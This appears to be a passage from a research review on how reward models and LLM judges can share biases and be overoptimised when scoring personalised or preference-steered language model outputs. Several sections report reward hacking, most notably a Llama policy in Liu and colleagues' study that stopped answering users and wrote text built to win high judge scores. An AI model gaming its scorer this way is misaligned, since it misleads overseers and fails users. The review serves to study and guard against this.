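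ArmoRM allows a partial check for this bias because it has two helpfulness objectives, one trained on human ratings and the other on GPT-4 ratings. If a steering method raised the GPT-4-trained score much more than the human-trained one, the gain might reflect a GPT-4 bias. Both objectives use the same backbone, so a similar rise in both wouldn't rule out a shared bias. ArmoRM also has no instruction-following objective trained on human ratings, so it doesn't allow the same comparison for instruction-following.

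*SimPO* (2024) is an example of a longer chain. It presents a method for training a policy on pairs of responses, and its strongest model, based on Gemma-2-9B, learned from pairs that ArmoRM had labelled. If y_w is the preferred response to prompt x and y_l the rejected one, training minimises the average of

−log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π(y_w | x) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l | x) − γ )

where π is the probability that the policy gives to a response, |y| is the response's length, β sets the scale and γ is a target margin. In plain terms, training makes each word of the preferred response more likely and each word of the rejected one less likely. Whatever ArmoRM consistently favours, the policy learns to produce.

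The paper mainly tested the policy on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, both with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Another version of GPT-4 had rated many of the examples that trained ArmoRM, which then labelled the examples that trained the policy.

The main experiments with instruction-trained Llama and Mistral models used a different reward model, PairRM, to label the training pairs. According to the paper, switching to ArmoRM "yields significantly improved performance". ArmoRM may simply be a better reward model, and it scored well on RewardBench at the time. But its labels may also agree more often with GPT-4 Turbo's choices, which would raise the win rate even if people saw no improvement. Having people, or a judge with no connection to GPT-4, compare the outputs could help separate these explanations.

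### Judges of their own answers, and of similar models

A judge is most closely related to a response it wrote itself. Li and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Panickssery and others, which found that language models could recognise their own writing and tended to prefer it. Researchers call this self-preference.

Self-preference can lower a method's score as well as raise it. On AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo compares each model's answers with its own. If it favours its own, the SimPO models' reported win rates are too low. Any advantage those models got from ArmoRM's labels would raise their win rates, so the direction of the total error is unclear.

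To look for self-preference, Li and colleagues compared rankings on AlpacaEval 2, where a version of GPT-4 is the judge, with rankings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote. The judge ranked one place higher on AlpacaEval 2, and the three Vicuna models, which are related to GPT-4, ranked 1.33 places higher on average. Li and colleagues infer that preference leakage can matter more than self-preference, but differences of about one place among four models are weak evidence for that.

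Self-preference is difficult to prove, since a strong model may rate its own answers higher because they are better. A convincing study needs a measure of quality that doesn't come from the judge. Goel and colleagues used such a measure to test the broader possibility that judges favour any model whose mistakes resemble their own.

Goel and colleagues gave 39 models 8,707 difficult questions with known answers, both as multiple-choice questions and in an open format. They used the multiple-choice results to measure each model's accuracy and how similar its answers were to each judge's. Nine judges then marked the open answers right or wrong without seeing the correct ones. To measure similarity, they extended error consistency to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to use the probability that each model gives to every option instead of only its top choice.

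This bias can change which model ranks higher. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B answered 41% of the multiple-choice questions correctly and Llama-3.1-70B answered 51%. But when Qwen2.5-72B judged their open-ended answers, it marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's.

Across all nine judges, the correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the score the judge gave it averaged 0.84. This could be partly because accurate models resemble accurate judges. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 for every judge, and it was generally lower for larger judges.

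When questions have a right answer, the bias probably arises because a judge is less likely to notice a mistake it would have made itself. A preference such as "be creative" has no right answer, but a similar bias could arise if the judge and the model it scores both treat rare adjectives as a sign of creativity. Goel and colleagues didn't test that kind of judgment. Li and colleagues found more leakage on subjective questions such as writing than on mathematics, so the problem is plausibly at least as serious for stated preferences.

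Goel and colleagues also report that models' mistakes are becoming more similar as they become more capable. If this trend has continued since 2025, a judge from a different developer provides less independence than it once did. That is still better than using the same model twice, but researchers should measure how similar the models' mistakes are where they can.

### When a shared bias cancels out

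The best defence of these evaluations is that a shared bias distorts a comparison only if the systems differ in the feature that the scorers favour. If a scorer adds b for every unit of some feature, then

measured lead = true lead + b × (f_A − f_B)

where f_A and f_B are the amounts of the feature in the two systems' answers. Suppose b is 0.4. If both systems have 1.5 units, the last term is zero, however biased the scorer is. If one has 1.5 and the other 0.5, the first gets a false lead of 0.4, enough for a 60% win rate between equally good systems.

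Many comparisons in the Amulet and T-POP papers have a strong defence against the charge of shared bias, because all the methods steer the same underlying models. Anything those models picked up from GPT-generated training text therefore affects every method to a similar degree. This defence wouldn't apply to a comparison between a Llama model and a Qwen model, since their training data may have given them different styles.

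A bias shared by the labeller and the judge could explain some of SimPO's results more easily than others. With the instruction-trained Llama-3-8B as the policy and PairRM as the labeller, SimPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 26.0% to 44.7%. Some of that rise could come from a bias that PairRM shares with GPT-4 Turbo, the judge. The best competing method learned from the same labels and reached 41.1%, so a shared bias is less likely to explain SimPO's 3.6-point lead over it.

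Methods trained on the same labels can still differ in style, and so absorb different amounts of the same bias. CPO, a competing method, produced answers about 50% longer than SimPO's. With the instruction-trained Mistral-7B, CPO scored higher than SimPO on Arena-Hard (22.6% to 21.0%), but SimPO scored higher on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 (32.1% to 23.8%). The SimPO paper suggests that Arena-Hard may favour long answers because it has no length penalty.

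The argument that shared bias cancels out in comparisons is weaker for stated preferences, because following them usually means changing the style. An answer that follows "be uplifting" will probably contain more praise than an ordinary answer, so a shared bias toward flattery won't cancel out when researchers compare a steered model with an unsteered one. It may not cancel out between two steering methods either. Amulet changes the model's word choices more than Linear Alignment does, and could gain more from any bias toward the words it adds.

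| Comparison | Is a shared bias likely to cancel out? |
|---|---|
| Steered and unsteered answers from the same model | No, if the scorers favour something that the steering adds |
| Two steering methods on the same model, with the same preference | Partly, if they change the style by similar amounts |
| Two training methods on the same labels | Mostly, if length and style stay similar |
| Models trained on text from different companies' models | There is no particular reason to expect it |

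Researchers can partly check for shared bias by measuring the suspected features in each system's answers, such as length, lists, exclamation marks and compliments. If these are about equal, a bias toward them can't explain much of the lead. To detect features nobody has thought of, they could train a classifier to tell the two systems' answers apart, as Li and colleagues did with their student models. If a good classifier does no better than chance, the systems probably don't differ enough for a style bias to matter. High accuracy is harder to interpret, since the answers may differ because one system follows the preference better.

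It is also useful to repeat the comparison with a different judge. T-POP's lead over Amulet depended much less on the choice of judge than its lead over plain prompting did. But a result that holds across judges can still be wrong if they all have the same bias.

A stricter check is to score the same answers with and without the stated preference. Suppose a method leads its baseline by 0.9 on the Bradley–Terry scale when the scorer's prompt includes "be uplifting", and by 0.5 when it includes no preference. Subtracting 0.5 from 0.9 removes any general bias toward the method's style, along with any real advantage in general quality, and leaves 0.4 that depends on the request. This works even if ArmoRM and GPT-4o share the same general bias, but it doesn't remove a shared mistake about what the preference means. If both treat exclamation marks as uplifting only when the user asks for an uplifting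 answer, the error stays in the 0.4, and finding it would require human readers.

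## What happens when a system is optimised against its scorer

A shared bias can distort a comparison even if nobody used the scorer to build either system. The distortion can grow much larger when researchers optimise a system against the scorer, because optimisation favours whatever the scorer rates highly, including responses it overrates. Researchers do this when they train a policy to raise a reward model's scores, or when they keep the best-scoring of several responses. Overoptimisation means continuing after the quality that the score stands for has stopped rising. Amulet's decline after too many iterations was a mild case of this.

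### How selection finds a scorer's errors

In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n responses to a prompt, the scorer rates them all, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Suppose each score is the response's true quality plus a random error, and both vary normally with a standard deviation of 1. With n = 16, the winner's score is on average 2.50 above the policy's usual level, but its quality is only 1.25 above. The other half is error, because a response is more likely to win if the scorer happens to overrate it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for this case:

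expected gain in quality = gain in score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If the error's standard deviation were 0.5 instead of 1, 80% of the gain in score would be real.

Random error of this kind makes the winner's score too high, but more selection still improves quality. A rare, large error is more dangerous. Suppose the user asks for an uplifting answer, and one in 1,000 of the policy's responses is nothing but compliments. These responses are 4 points worse than average, but the scorer rates them above everything else. A test on 500 randomly sampled responses would include none of them about 61% of the time, so the scorer could look very accurate.

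| n | Divergence (nats) | Quality gain without the flaw | Chance that the winner is all compliments | Quality gain with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.4% | 0.71 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.25 | 1.6% | 1.17 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.77 | 9.5% | 1.22 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.29 | 63.2% | −1.69 |

The flaw barely matters at n = 16, but at n = 1,000 it makes the selected responses worse than unselected ones. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) cites a similar theoretical result, that best-of-n sampling overoptimises at large n if the reward model's error stays fixed.

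The divergence column shows how far selection has moved the system from the original policy. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which takes the logarithm of how much more likely each response has become and averages it over the new system's responses. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For best-of-n sampling, the usual formula is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the original policy and keeps the one that scores highest. A response that outscores a share u of the policy's responses is kept only if the other n − 1 all score lower, so selection makes it n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before. At n = 16, the best response becomes 16 times as likely, one at the 90th percentile 3.3 times as likely, and the median one about 1/2,000 as likely. The KL divergence from the original policy is the average logarithm of this ratio over the selected responses,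 which is ln 16 − 15/16, or 1.84 nats.

The formula assumes that the policy has many possible responses and that their scores don't tie. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the true divergence can be very different when these assumptions fail. If a policy has two equally likely responses, the divergence is at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. The formula could therefore overstate the change for a preference such as "be concise", where a policy may write the same short answer many times.

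### The gold-standard method

Measuring overoptimisation with people is expensive because researchers need new human ratings at every stage. Gao and colleagues introduced a cheaper method, which later studies have adopted. They used a reward model with six billion parameters as the "gold standard" in place of human judgment. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used most of those labels to train smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against one of the smaller models and checked the results with the gold standard.

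If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

- Best-of-n sampling: d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

Reinforcement learning here means repeatedly adjusting the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. In both formulas, α is roughly how much optimisation helps at first, and β is how strongly the scorer's errors eventually reduce quality. Their values differ between the two methods.

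For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which is 4 nats or about 147 responses per prompt. With 16 responses per prompt, the gold score would already be at 90% of its peak. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), so invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.4 would put it at about 20 nats.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000. The curve then predicted results up to n = 60,000, which is a strong test. Larger scorers had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked higher. More training data also helped, although scorers trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

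These experiments used GPT-3 models, so the numbers don't carry over to current systems. The gold standard was also a model, so the experiments can't detect its errors. Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might not hold for policies capable of manipulating the scorer. They thought their own models were too weak to do this.

### Reasoning judges as training targets

In March 2026, Liu and colleagues applied the same design to newer judges, in the study behind the earlier Arena-Hard v2 example. Their gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. It scored about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9, and they trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to give the same scores. The non-reasoning judges gave a score immediately, while the reasoning judges wrote out their thinking first. The reasoning judges were trained on gpt-oss-120b's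 reasoning, then on whether their scores matched its scores.

They used these judges to train three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, for up to 1,200 steps of reinforcement learning. Throughout training, they scored the policies' answers to 1,000 held-out prompts with both the training judge and gpt-oss-120b.

Most policies trained with non-reasoning judges eventually reached the training judge's top score of 9, while their gold scores fell. With larger judges, gold scores peaked higher and fell later, much as Gao and colleagues had found, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent the decline.

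In the main experiments with 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the gold scores kept rising. This table shows how closely each judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b on ordinary responses (100 is perfect) and the results of training against it.

| Training judge | Agreement with the gold standard | High gold scores at the end? |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning, 14B | 87.8 | No |
| Non-reasoning, 14B, with gpt-oss-120b's scoring criteria | 89.7 | No |
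| Reasoning, 8B, without gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 86.0 | No |
| Reasoning, 8B, with short reasoning | 79.9 | No |
| Reasoning, 4B | 85.9 | Yes |
| Reasoning, 8B | 89.3 | Yes |

The judge with the highest agreement failed, while one with nearly the lowest seemed to succeed. Agreement on ordinary responses therefore does little to predict how well a judge will hold up when a system is trained against it.

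The high scores also didn't reflect better responses. The gold scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply. Liu and colleagues inspected 100 of the Llama policy's responses and found that it had stopped doing what users asked. All 100 instead contained text that led the judge to rate them highly. The judge's prompt already included a warning against responses written to win a high score, and several stronger warnings didn't help.

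The same Llama policy won 89.6% of creative-writing comparisons with Gemini-2.0-flash on Arena-Hard v2, where GPT-4.1 was the judge. Gemini 2.5 won 85.2% and GPT-4.1 itself won 78.6%. A version trained with a judge that compared pairs of responses won 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on difficult technical prompts, where the opponent was o3-mini. These figures are corrected for length and formatting. Without the correction, the second version won 99.2% on creative writing, so the correction removed only a small part of the inflation in the win rate.

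*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which strong judges accepted trivial scraps of text as answers.

The result has limits. The two Qwen policies did less well on Arena-Hard v2, and the Llama policy trained with the single-response judge won only 39.1% of comparisons on the technical prompts. Training took about 120 hours on dozens of GPUs, so a light steering experiment is unlikely to produce the same result by accident. OpenAI made both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, which may explain part of the transfer. Even so, a small policy reached a near-leading score on a popular benchmark without doing what users asked.

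### Tests with known answers

Liu and colleagues had to read responses to find out what had gone wrong. On maths questions, researchers can check the judge's verdicts against the correct answers, and two later studies that did this found a similar gap.

Zhou had a Qwen3 model with four billion parameters answer school maths questions, judge its own answers without seeing the solutions, and train on its verdicts. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed near 20%. Judges that had played no part in the training also became less able to tell right from wrong:

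| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before training | Wrong answers accepted, after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the training judge | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |

After training, the Llama judge accepted 65% of correct answers and 57% of wrong ones, so its approval meant very little.

Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the policy answer without reasoning first. When it could reason, its accuracy was about 84%, and after training the judge overstated that by only nine points. The overstatement can't exceed the share of wrong answers, because a judge can wrongly accept only those. Likewise, if a policy already follows "be concise" 95% of the time, a judge that accepts or rejects each response can exaggerate its compliance by at most five points. The judge can exaggerate compliance with "be creative" by much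 more if the policy rarely manages to be creative.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small policies against eight judges in 12 combinations. The judges' acceptance rates rose in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded them, but average accuracy on held-out questions never rose by more than four points. With a weak judge, the smaller policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 9%, while the judge came to accept nearly everything. With a stronger judge from the same family, accuracy stayed at 33% and acceptance rose from 47% to 58%.

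When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger policy gained about five points, so the judge was at least part of the reason it had not improved before. The smaller policy showed no clear gain even with this reward. The models were small and the training run was short, but the results suggest that training against a more accurate judge does less damage. A judge's size alone is a poor predictor of how often a policy will fool it, since judges from three families, all with seven or eight billion parameters, differed widely on this measure.

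### What a held-out judge can show

A common safeguard is to optimise against one scorer and test with another. This works well if the second scorer's verdict gets worse, as it did with the non-reasoning judges, because researchers know that something is wrong. A better verdict is much weaker evidence that the policy has improved. GPT-4.1 differed from the training judge in size and developer, compared two responses instead of scoring one, and was used on a different set of prompts, but the policy's win rate was still about 90%.

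Suppose researchers train a policy for thousands of steps to raise ArmoRM's instruction-following score for "be uplifting", then report that it wins 85% of comparisons judged by GPT-4o. The policy may have become more uplifting, or it may have learned to produce a kind of response that both scorers overrate. The second outcome is possible even if the scorers shared no bias on ordinary responses, because training can expose a weakness that neither had shown before.

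The more a system is optimised against a scorer, the more likely it is to find responses that score well without following the stated preferences. T-POP learns from at most 100 choices, and Amulet uses ArmoRM only to select three settings, so neither has much opportunity to find such responses. A held-out judge is therefore a reasonable check on these methods, but a poor one for a policy trained against a scorer for many thousands of steps.

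### Combining several scorers

If scorers make different mistakes, averaging their scores should reduce how much a model can gain by exploiting each mistake. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a formal reason for this. More of the gain from optimisation carries over to true quality when the combined score is closer to true quality on the original policy's responses. An early study, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), reported encouraging results for the approach, but it relied on synthetic labels.

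In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human preference data to test the effects of optimising against a reward model. They pretrained the same kind of language model five times with different random seeds, then made five reward models from each. The reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary responses. But when two reward models with different pretraining each picked the best of the same 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time, and each scored the other's picks lower. Reward models with the same pretraining overrated each other's picks.

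Averaging reward models worked better when their pretraining differed. On a summarisation task, best-of-n sampling with a single reward model produced summaries that beat the original policy's 85.3% of the time. The figure was 87.3% with five reward models that had the same pretraining and 90% with five that had different pretraining. A larger reward model trained on the same data judged the summaries, so these figures may overstate the gains. Eisenstein and colleagues found more overoptimisation when they checked their reinforcement learning results with a separate judge.

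Averaging the reward models' scores couldn't remove errors that all the models made. About 8% of the responses in the helpfulness data were lists, but even after training with the average of five reward models, around half of the policy's responses were lists. Summaries doubled in length in one task. In another, which rewarded factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers. A researcher testing whether the model follows a preference for concise answers might mistake these shorter summaries for success.

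Zhou tried a stricter combination that accepted an answer only if judges from three different families all accepted it. After training, it still accepted 55% of the wrong answers. If the three judges' errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 47%, so most of the failure came from each judge individually accepting too many wrong answers. Training the policy directly against the combined judges didn't solve the problem either.

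### Limiting the change, or stopping early

Another remedy is to penalise the policy for moving away from its starting point. Training then maximises

score − β ln( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

where π is the current policy, π₀ is the original one and β sets the size of the penalty. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty made training stop at a smaller divergence but didn't raise the gold score at any given divergence. Stopping early would have done the same. They cautioned that the result might depend on their training settings.

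Liu and colleagues found no benefit from the penalty in 2026. They trained the Llama policy against the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge with four penalty sizes, from 0.001 to 0.1, and the gold score fell in every case. They didn't report the same test with a reasoning judge.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that a divergence penalty worked fairly well against reward hacking. Gradient regularisation did better, especially with weak reward models, by discouraging solutions where small changes to the policy have large effects on the objective. But the paper measures success by win rates from GPT-4.1 Nano, which a policy could also inflate.

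A divergence penalty has a particular drawback for stated preferences, because following a preference usually means changing the style. A penalty strong enough to rule out strange, overrated responses might also rule out the blunt or highly creative ones that the user asked for. This conflict is smaller if the original policy's prompt also includes the preference.

Early stopping avoids this conflict but needs a reliable signal of when to stop. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used an overoptimisation detector to decide when to stop, and got higher GPT-4-judged win rates than with a divergence penalty. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the gold score fell with non-reasoning judges, which would have been a good signal. But it kept rising with the two reasoning judges that led to high gold scores, so it gave no signal to stop, although its sudden jump was a reason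 to read the responses.

There may also be no time to stop training that avoids a tradeoff. In 33 of Wang's 42 training runs, the judge was already accepting many more wrong answers before the policy's accuracy during training peaked. Stopping when that increase first appeared would have meant giving up some improvement, while waiting for the peak would have meant accepting more wrong answers.

Researchers can also retrain the scorer on the policy's latest responses. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the same amount of reinforcement learning into k rounds, with a new scorer each time, would raise the final gold score by β·d·ln k. They didn't test this, and the calculation assumes that the labeller can recognise bad responses. New labels from gpt-oss-120b wouldn't have helped with the Llama policy, because it rated the policy's bad responses highly too.

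### Changing how the scorer works

Testing with a scorer of different origin helps somewhat but isn't enough on its own. Zhou's Llama judge accepted far fewer of the wrong answers than the training judge did, though its acceptance rate also rose.

Changing the judging procedure had a much larger effect in Zhou's experiments. The judge accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers when it had to commit to its own answer before using the policy's, compared with 71.9% when it was only prompted to recompute the solution. The improvement lasted when Zhou trained with this procedure.

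Having the judge write its own answer first probably won't work as well for stated preferences as it does for maths. In maths, the judge can reject any answer that doesn't match its own, but two excellent uplifting answers may have almost no words in common. Arena-Hard v2's prompt for technical questions tells the judge to write its own answer before comparing the two responses, but the Llama policy trained on pairwise verdicts still won 86.2% of those comparisons.

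## Checking scores against people and direct measurements

Researchers found many of the errors described so far by comparing scores with evidence such as known correct answers or their own reading of the responses, rather than with another scorer. A short program can check some stated preferences with very little effort. Others need human readers, ideally the people who made the request.

### Preferences that a program can measure

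A program can count the words when a user asks for a concise answer, and count headings and bullet points when the user asks for plain paragraphs. If the user asks for an answer in Spanish, language-identification software can check whether it is.

These measurements can expose a scorer's errors. Suppose a judge compares a steering method with a baseline on 500 questions, all with the preference "be concise", and the method wins 62% of the time. Sorting these invented verdicts by word count gives a different picture:

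| The method's answer was | Comparisons | Judge chose the method's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly shorter | 300 | 180 (60%) |
| About the same length | 120 | 66 (55%) |
| Clearly longer | 80 | 64 (80%) |
| **All** | **500** | **310 (62%)** |

The method did best when it failed to shorten its answers. In the 380 comparisons with a clear difference in length, the judge chose the longer answer 184 times (48%), about what chance would give. Some of those 184 verdicts may be right, because the shorter answer could have left out something the user needed, and a researcher can read them to check.

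Word counts also show how concise the answers actually are, whereas a win rate only shows how one system compares with another.

Direct measurements can be wrong too. A word count would give "Look after it" top marks for concision, so researchers also need to check that the response answers the question. Reading level is harder to measure. The widely used Flesch–Kincaid formula estimates the US school grade a reader would need:

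grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The 19-word battery answer from the first section is one sentence with 24 syllables, which puts it at grade 6.7. Splitting it into three six-word sentences and dropping one "and" lowers it to grade 1.8, but that wouldn't help a child who didn't know what a terminal was. The formula can show that a method has done nothing to simplify its answers, but a low grade doesn't prove that the answers are easy to understand.

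A measured feature is also only useful if researchers know whether more or less of it is better. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested a correction for judges that favour long answers. On a set of news summaries, human raters gave longer summaries higher ratings (a correlation of 0.79), and the correction lowered the judge's success rate at finding the best summaries from 0.52 to 0.43. The correction helped only when the reference rankings didn't also favour length. Shorter is better when the request is "be concise", but when it is "be formal" or "be creative", a word count alone can't show whether the judge's preference for longer answers is an error.

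No program measures "creative" or "uplifting" well. A count of rare words would reward "unwavelmable", the non-word from Amulet's sample answer. A sentiment classifier, which rates how positive a text sounds, is another trained scorer with its own biases. The right answer also depends on the reader. After a failed exam, one student might find a cheerful reply comforting and another might find it irritating.

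### Do average rankings fit individual users?

A judge that agreed perfectly with the average voter might still be a poor guide to what one person wants. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) examined 115 Chatbot Arena users who had each voted on at least 25 pairs of answers. It ranked the models for each user from that user's votes alone, then compared each ranking with the one from everyone's votes.

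They did this with both the Bradley–Terry model and Elo, a rating system from chess. Elo updates the ratings after every vote:

new rating = old rating + 32 × (result − expected result)

A win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. The expected result depends on the difference between the two models' ratings. If the ratings are equal, the winner gains 16 points and the loser drops 16.

| | Elo | Bradley–Terry |
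|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between a user's ranking and the overall one | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.39 to 0.48 | −0.01 to 0.10 |
| Users with a statistically significant correlation | 42.6% | 9.6% |

A correlation of 0.04 would mean that the overall ranking barely predicts what a typical user prefers. Gârbacea and colleagues favour this interpretation and suggest that Bradley–Terry picks up individual preferences, while Elo smooths them toward the overall ranking.

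But noise is a more likely explanation for the gap between the two columns. Both come from the same votes by the same people, so differences in taste can't explain it. Each user's Elo ratings also used only that user's votes, so it's hard to see how they could drift toward the overall ranking. These users asked 59 different questions on average, and the data covers 20 models, so a typical model appeared in only about six of a user's comparisons. If a model won its only two comparisons, Bradley–Terry would estimate its strength as infinite and put it at the top, while Elo would raise it by only about 30 points.

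Noise lowers the Elo correlation as well. Suppose two rankings from separate sets of one user's votes had a correlation of 0.25. Even if that user's real preferences matched the overall ranking exactly, the correlation between either of those rankings and the overall ranking would be only about √0.25, or 0.5. Gârbacea and colleagues could estimate this effect by splitting each user's votes in half and comparing the two rankings, but their main results don't include this test. An average correlation of 0.43 could therefore reflect either large or fairly small differences between users.

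Gârbacea and colleagues also tried to predict each user's ratings from the topics and style of the user's questions. Their predictions had less error than using the average user's ratings for everyone, by 35% for Elo and 12% for Bradley–Terry. This is some evidence of real individual differences, but the test covered only 18 users, and they used those same 18 to choose the prediction model's design.

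### Can a judge stand in for a particular user?

A judge might do better if it knew something about the user. Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, gave GPT-4 and three other models a description of a real person and asked which of two responses that person had chosen. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, while GPT-4 was right 73% of the time for chatbot answers from the PRISM dataset, 64% for survey questions and 59% for reactions to upsetting news articles.

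It did much better (95%) on a set of Reddit posts where one response clearly matched the person's description and the other didn't. Dong and colleagues consider that task closer to following instructions than to personalisation, so this result is the most encouraging of the four for stated preferences. However, matching a fact about someone is easier than judging whether an answer is uplifting.

GPT-4's accuracy on PRISM may have little to do with the individual users. When Dong and colleagues cut the user description to its least important item, overall accuracy stayed at 73%. GPT-4 was probably choosing the response that most people would like. On the survey questions, the same cut lowered accuracy from 63% to 59%, so the fuller descriptions helped slightly.

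Newer methods don't seem to have solved the problem. P-GenRM and P-Check, the 2026 scorers described earlier, reached 68% and 65% on PRISM. They used different pairs of responses, so the figures aren't directly comparable with GPT-4's.

Asking GPT-4 to rate its certainty from 1 to 100 helped to identify its more reliable verdicts. On PRISM, verdicts rated at least 80 were right about 90% of the time, but they covered only 120 of 991 comparisons. A researcher could keep those verdicts and ask people to judge the rest, which would save roughly an eighth of the human work.

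Other people also struggle to guess what someone will choose. Dong and colleagues had three people predict each of 300 survey answers from the same descriptions. Their majority vote was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 62.3% for GPT-4. Hiring annotators to judge what users would find uplifting may therefore be no better than asking GPT-4. The annotators' task should be easier because they would know what the user had asked for, but the user's own verdict is still the best evidence.

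### A trial with the users themselves

PReF, a personalisation method from Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, is one of the few that researchers have tested on users' own choices. It gives each user a personal reward function, built from shared parts:

r(x, y) = λ₁φ₁(x, y) + λ₂φ₂(x, y) + … + λ_Jφ_J(x, y)

Each φ scores the response y to the prompt x on one dimension, such as how formal or how brief it is. Each user has their own weights λ, which can be negative, so someone who likes short answers would have a negative weight on elaborateness. PReF learns the dimensions in advance, so it only has to estimate a few weights for a new user.

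Shenfeld and colleagues recruited 28 volunteers and showed each 30 prompts with two answers. PReF learned each volunteer's weights from the first 15 choices. In the last 15, one answer came from GPT-4o and the other was a version of it personalised with those weights. The volunteers didn't know the task had two parts. They chose the personalised answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%).

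The margin of error is 9.6 points either way, which is wide for 420 choices. It would be about 4.5 points if every choice were independent. But someone who likes the personalised style will tend to choose it repeatedly, so 15 choices from one person give less information than single choices from 15 people. The 420 choices give the same precision as about 92 independent ones. For the same reason, adding volunteers to a study like this usually improves precision more than asking each volunteer more questions.

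The trial is good evidence that real people preferred PReF's answers to GPT-4o's, but weaker evidence that the answers suited each person. Perhaps most people would have liked the changes, whoever they were meant for. Giving each volunteer some answers personalised for a different volunteer would help show whether matching answers to the person made a difference.

The human result was also lower than the judged ones. In tests with simulated users, each with two preferences such as brevity, a judge picked PReF's answers 83% of the time after 10 choices and 85% after 20. The volunteers' 67% came after 15 choices, using dimensions learned from the same simulated data. The tests differed in other ways, and real people have more complicated tastes than a simulated user with two traits, but a researcher who had only the judged figures would still have overestimated the human result.

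### Does a more accurate reward model produce better answers?

Researchers often test a personalised reward model by checking how often it picks the response in a pair that the user preferred. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, tested whether higher accuracy on this task leads to better results when the reward model steers a policy.

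They used reward-guided decoding, which adds the reward to the policy's own preference for each candidate token:

score(token) = log π(token) + λ · r(token)

Here π is the policy's probability, r is the reward and λ sets the steering strength. Rezk and colleagues measured "policy accuracy", the share of pairs in which this combined score was higher for the response the user preferred.

On a dataset of text summaries, the correlation (Kendall's τ) between reward-model accuracy and policy accuracy was between 0.08 and 0.31, depending on the size of the policy. Kendall's τ compares how many pairs of methods two measures rank in the same order with how many they rank in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.08 means that the method with the more accurate reward model also had the higher policy accuracy in 54% of pairs, and a τ of 0.31 means that it did in about 66%. Only eight methods had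 both measurements, so the correlations are imprecise. One method's reward model was 78% accurate, but the largest policy was 53% accurate with that method and 65% accurate with no reward model.

Policy accuracy still concerns responses that already exist. To test what the policies wrote, Rezk and colleagues created Pref-LaMP, in which a model writes a title for a researcher's abstract. They compared the model's title with the researcher's own, using ROUGE-1, which counts shared words, and BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare meanings. These are some of the results for a policy with seven billion parameters:

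| Method | Reward-model accuracy | ROUGE-1 | BERTScore | Own reward model preferred the steered title |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 45.5 | 70.2 | – |
| One reward model for all users | 85.0% | 46.0 | 70.8 | 99.9% |
| GenARM, also shared by all users | 83.9% | 45.2 | 70.5 | 99.8% |
| LoRE, personalised | 65.6% | 46.0 | 70.8 | 73.7% |
| Examples of the user's past choices in the prompt | – | 48.9 | 72.2 | – |

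The shared reward model and LoRE differ by almost 20 points in accuracy, but the titles produced with them match the researchers' own equally well. Putting relevant examples in the prompt produced closer matches than either. The last column shows that GenARM's reward model scored titles it had helped to produce higher than unsteered ones almost every time, even though the steered titles shared slightly fewer words with the researchers' own.

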